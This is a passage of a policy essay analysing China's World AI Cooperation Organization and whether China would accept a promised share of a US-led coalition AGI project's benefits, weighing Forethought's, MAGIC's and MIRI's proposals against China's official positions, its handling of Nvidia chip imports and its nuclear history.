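Schaefer sees WAICO as a way of moving developing countries onto China's AI "stack", the chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together. China could do this without coercion, because switching suppliers later would be difficult. If a government's engineers trained in Shanghai on Chinese tools, built the country's tax software on a Chinese model and bought Chinese servers to run it, they could still move to an American or Indian supplier. But they would have to rewrite the software, replace the machines and retrain the staff. Blablová similarly expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

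Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, also writing for CEIAS, worries more about the officials. Organisations that train civil servants and set technical standards gradually shape what counts as normal practice, and he fears that WAICO will make state control of information look like one respectable option among several. His worry is reasonable, since China, WAICO's host, censors its own internet. But WAICO has hardly begun to work, and Caster calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than impactful so far.

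Chinese officials deny that membership restricts countries. WAICO will not affect members' cooperation with third parties or put unnecessary limits on their AI development, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said in November that every country should develop AI systems to suit its own culture and needs, according to *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026). These assurances address the fear of formal restrictions, but not the situation Schaefer describes, in which switching becomes expensive.

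A better reply is that most countries will depend on foreign AI, because few can train a frontier model. The rest will mostly choose between Chinese and American technology. Blablová mentions confusing and rapidly changing American policies, including short-lived export licences for foreign access to the models of Anthropic, a leading American developer, and thinks that China may look like the steadier partner. (She also cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.) A country that has downloaded a Chinese model can at least keep using it. This is a good argument for the free models but a much weaker one for Chinese cloud services, which a supplier can cut off like any other.

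Schaefer calls the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations. She thinks it may appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not write. But she wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that WAICO is gaining ground.

The members' own statements support this. Xinhua reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body whose members include six of WAICO's founders, welcomes it as a step towards rules that also serve countries still building their digital capacity. Praise at a launch commits a government to little, but one with no frontier laboratory and little say elsewhere has an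 obvious reason to want to join.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, suggests that China's promise to protect countries from exclusion probably carries more weight in countries without frontier laboratories, which are most of the world. She finds China's claim to belong to the developing world harder to believe as its economic power grows, and she doubts that Beijing would put equality before its political preferences. For example, she cannot imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to reduce its reliance on Chinese language models by building one on its own data. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so this example is a poor guide to how it would treat Kenya or Brazil. A fairer test would be whether China helps a WAICO member build a model good enough to take customers from Chinese companies.

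## Would China accept a promised share of a rival project's benefits?

China would probably refuse a share of the benefits if it had to give up frontier AI of its own in return, but it might well accept money or access without that condition. Both judgements are inferences, because China does not respond to such an offer in any of the official texts discussed so far, from the 2023 Initiative to Xi's speech of July 2026. The detailed proposals come from researchers, not governments.

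### Three proposals

A coalition AGI project is a joint effort by several states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, describes a US-led version modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. The other founders would be the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that the chip industry depends on, namely the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Non-members "in good standing" would receive equity and other benefits, and all other countries would lose AI-related trade. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought calls this work in progress and says it does not plan to pursue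 it. This version is still the most useful of the three to test because it puts numbers on the offer.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure laboratory, perhaps in a neutral country like Singapore, and a moratorium on advanced AI everywhere else. Any state could join, members would share the benefits equitably, and the United States and China could champion the project together. Members would impose export controls on AI chips against states that stayed out. China would do better under this plan than under Forethought's because it could help found the project, but its companies would still have to stop frontier work.

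The third proposal is that nobody build AGI for now, perhaps for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a halt through an Executive Council, with the two as its initial members. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears AI could cause human extinction. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. People could keep using existing AI. The plan offers China equal standing with Washington but no windfall. It would also have China help enforce chip export controls against countries outside the agreement, which would be awkward given its speeches on behalf of the developing world.

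### Forethought's terms against China's demands

Forethought's draft treaty sets two conditions for good standing. A country must not have tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission, and it must not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. The training limit is generous compared with similar proposals, several of which set thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). But it would bind any Chinese company that tried to stay at the frontier, and Forethought's summary says that countries in good standing agree to stop training frontier models. The condition on cyberattacks could be just as difficult for China. The US has accused it of state-backed hacking for years, which China denies, and the project's members would vote on whether China qualified.

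In return, countries in good standing would share 10 per cent of the equity, half divided equally and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, China would receive about 0.03 per cent from the equal split and 0.86 per cent for its population, or about 0.9 per cent in total. The United States would hold 52 per cent. China could also buy restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and receive a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

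Forethought would prefer China to join. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this more likely, but also excludes China from the group because it presumes the United States would object. China could still join as an ordinary member and buy part of the 23 per cent of equity on offer to later investors. Votes would be allocated by equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would together hold 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to pass these decisions without China's votes, even if China bought the whole 23 per cent.

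| China's demand | As a non-member in good standing | As a member that buys equity |
|---|---|---|
| A share in the benefits | Met: just under 1% of equity, paid access to models, trade | Met: profits in proportion to investment |
| Freedom to develop | Refused: no frontier training, no right to buy frontier chips | Partly met: may buy frontier chips, but large training runs need approval |
| A say in the rules | Refused: influence is a benefit of membership | Partly met: votes, but the founders can outvote it |
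| No exclusive groups | Refused: the project seeks a monopoly on AGI | Partly met: China may join, but not as a founder |

(The draft is a little unclear on whether the free equity carries votes. At 1 per cent it would hardly matter.)

The offer looks better by a different moral standard. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from a right to help govern it. Forethought's terms partly meet that claim, but China has asked for much more.

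### The case for refusal

One can put the case for expecting a refusal in four premises:

- The promise gives China income or access, but not the ability to build advanced AI.
- China's official texts ask for that ability and for a say in the rules.
- Those texts are a good guide to what China would accept.
- Whoever makes the promise can break it later.

Access does bring some capability. If the project's AI were much better than any Chinese model, Chinese laboratories could use it to design drugs or write software that they could not produce alone. But the model would stay on the project's computers, and the project could cut them off. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that a ban on developing competing models, which is very nearly what Forethought asks for, could undermine a recipient's ability to build technology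 independently.

The assumption about official texts is the weakest of the four. Governments ask for more than they expect to get, and in 2024 China let its complaints about monopolies and coercive measures be dropped from the UN resolution. But China gave up only some wording then, whereas closing its frontier laboratories would mean losing an industry and perhaps military strength, so this is only modest evidence that it would settle for less here.

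The worry about broken promises seems to me the hardest to answer, and it would remain even if China wanted only money. Dennis and colleagues point out that international commitments often lack strong enforcement. For example, a longstanding UN target calls for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023.

AGI would make such a promise harder to trust. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a "power shift problem", in which a penalty that would deter the United States from breaking its promise today might look trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. American intentions could also change with the next president. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change the incentives when a state believes its survival is at stake. Patell and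 Guest, however, think partial reassurance may be enough for a rival that is unsure whether AI will bring such dominance or whether the United States would abuse it.

Equity would give China limited reassurance. Shares are legal property, but Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and Beijing could expect its shares to be treated the same way. Early delivery is better, because China could keep whatever it had already received. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on strategic benefit-sharing, suggests small reversible steps, in which China would halt its frontier programme without dismantling it and could restart if Washington cheated. It also suggests escrow, where a third party holds something valuable that the cheater would forfeit. Both remedies weaken with time, since a programme halted for three years would be of little use against a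 rival that had kept advancing.

The same essay distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, and expresses doubt that benefits alone would persuade China to stop. Forethought's proposal does share some power, by giving every founder switches to shut down the project's data centres and part of the encrypted model. These measures would protect Japan or Germany from an American takeover of the project, but they would do nothing for China. Giving Beijing one of the switches would probably make the promise more credible than doubling China's equity would.

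Other countries outside the project might accept an offer that China refuses. Lesotho, for example, has no frontier laboratory to close, and its share per person would be nearly 20 times China's because half of the free equity is divided equally among countries. Most such countries would give up nothing by accepting the condition on training, though they would still weigh the offer against free Chinese models and membership of WAICO.

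### What China did when it could buy American chips

China's conduct over Nvidia's chips is better evidence than its speeches. Nvidia had weakened its H20 chip to comply with American rules. The US government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied the allegations, but in the following weeks officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

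The H200 is much more powerful. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the United States began reviewing applications case by case, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet in July an American official told Congress that very few of the chips had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

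By then Beijing was licensing imports itself. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries came in August and that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

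US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the weak sales to "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The chips stored in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing, more than its companies, was the obstacle. They also amount to a lot of computing power. Linked together and running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 600,000 H200s could finish a training run at Forethought's limit in about seven weeks.

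AsiaOne attributes the import limits to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. That fits the case for refusal quite well, because Beijing rationed H200s even though buying them did not oblige China to stop developing anything. An offer with such a condition would presumably be less welcome. On the other hand, a dividend from an AGI project would not take sales from anyone, whereas imported chips take them from Huawei, and Beijing still let some chips in. The episode also counts against reading the official texts too literally, since China had complained about barriers to the supply of technology and then imposed one itself.

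### What China did agree to in 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to set up an AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought it could help keep disputes from escalating.

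The November meeting is more telling because of its timing. Washington announced its rule on renting chips abroad on 16 November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. By Bessent's account, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. So China could easily have made the end of chip controls a condition for agreeing on safety, but did not.

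These understandings place the same obligations on both sides, and neither side gives up the ability to build anything. A benefit promise on Forethought's terms would be very different. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says that fairness between the two countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", and that reciprocity means neither stands above the other. He was talking about relations in general, but it is hard to see how China could reconcile these principles with a project in which the United States holds 52 per cent of the votes. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would fit them much better.

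### The nuclear comparison

China has faced a technology monopoly before. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to make one, but broke the promise in 1959. When the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, Beijing denounced the treaty as an attempt to preserve their nuclear monopoly. China tested its own bomb in October 1964 and declared it meant to break that monopoly. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power, a status open only to states that had tested before 1967.

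China rejected an unequal arrangement when it was at a disadvantage, but accepted one once it was among the favored countries. A stronger power has also broken a promise to share technology with China. This record suggests that China would refuse a promised share of the benefits as an outsider, but might consider joining as a founding member.

However, I would not put much weight on a single case. Twenty-eight years passed between the test and the treaty, and the Cold War ended during that time, so China's possession of the bomb was not the only thing that had changed. A country with a working bomb also keeps its deterrent even if others build better ones, whereas a country that catches up in AI can fall behind again within a year. And nuclear weapons earn no income, so nobody could have offered China a large share of the profits in 1963.

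### What China would have without a deal

China's answer also depends on how well it would do alone, and its models are strong. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, before Kimi K3 was released, that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that expects to stay only a few months behind would be giving up a great deal in exchange for 1 per cent of a rival project's benefits.

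China is much weaker in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so it does not measure the overall gap between China and the United States. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying that the controls work.

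If computing power decides who builds AGI, China's chances of building it alone could fall, and exclusion from AI trade would become a serious threat. Forethought's offer would then look more attractive. But a coalition far ahead of China would have less to fear from breaking its word, which is the power shift problem Patell and Guest describe. China might then try to sabotage the project, or even attack it, instead of accepting a share. An offer would be easiest to believe early on, while China could still restart its own programme if the coalition cheated, but that is also when China has the least reason to accept.
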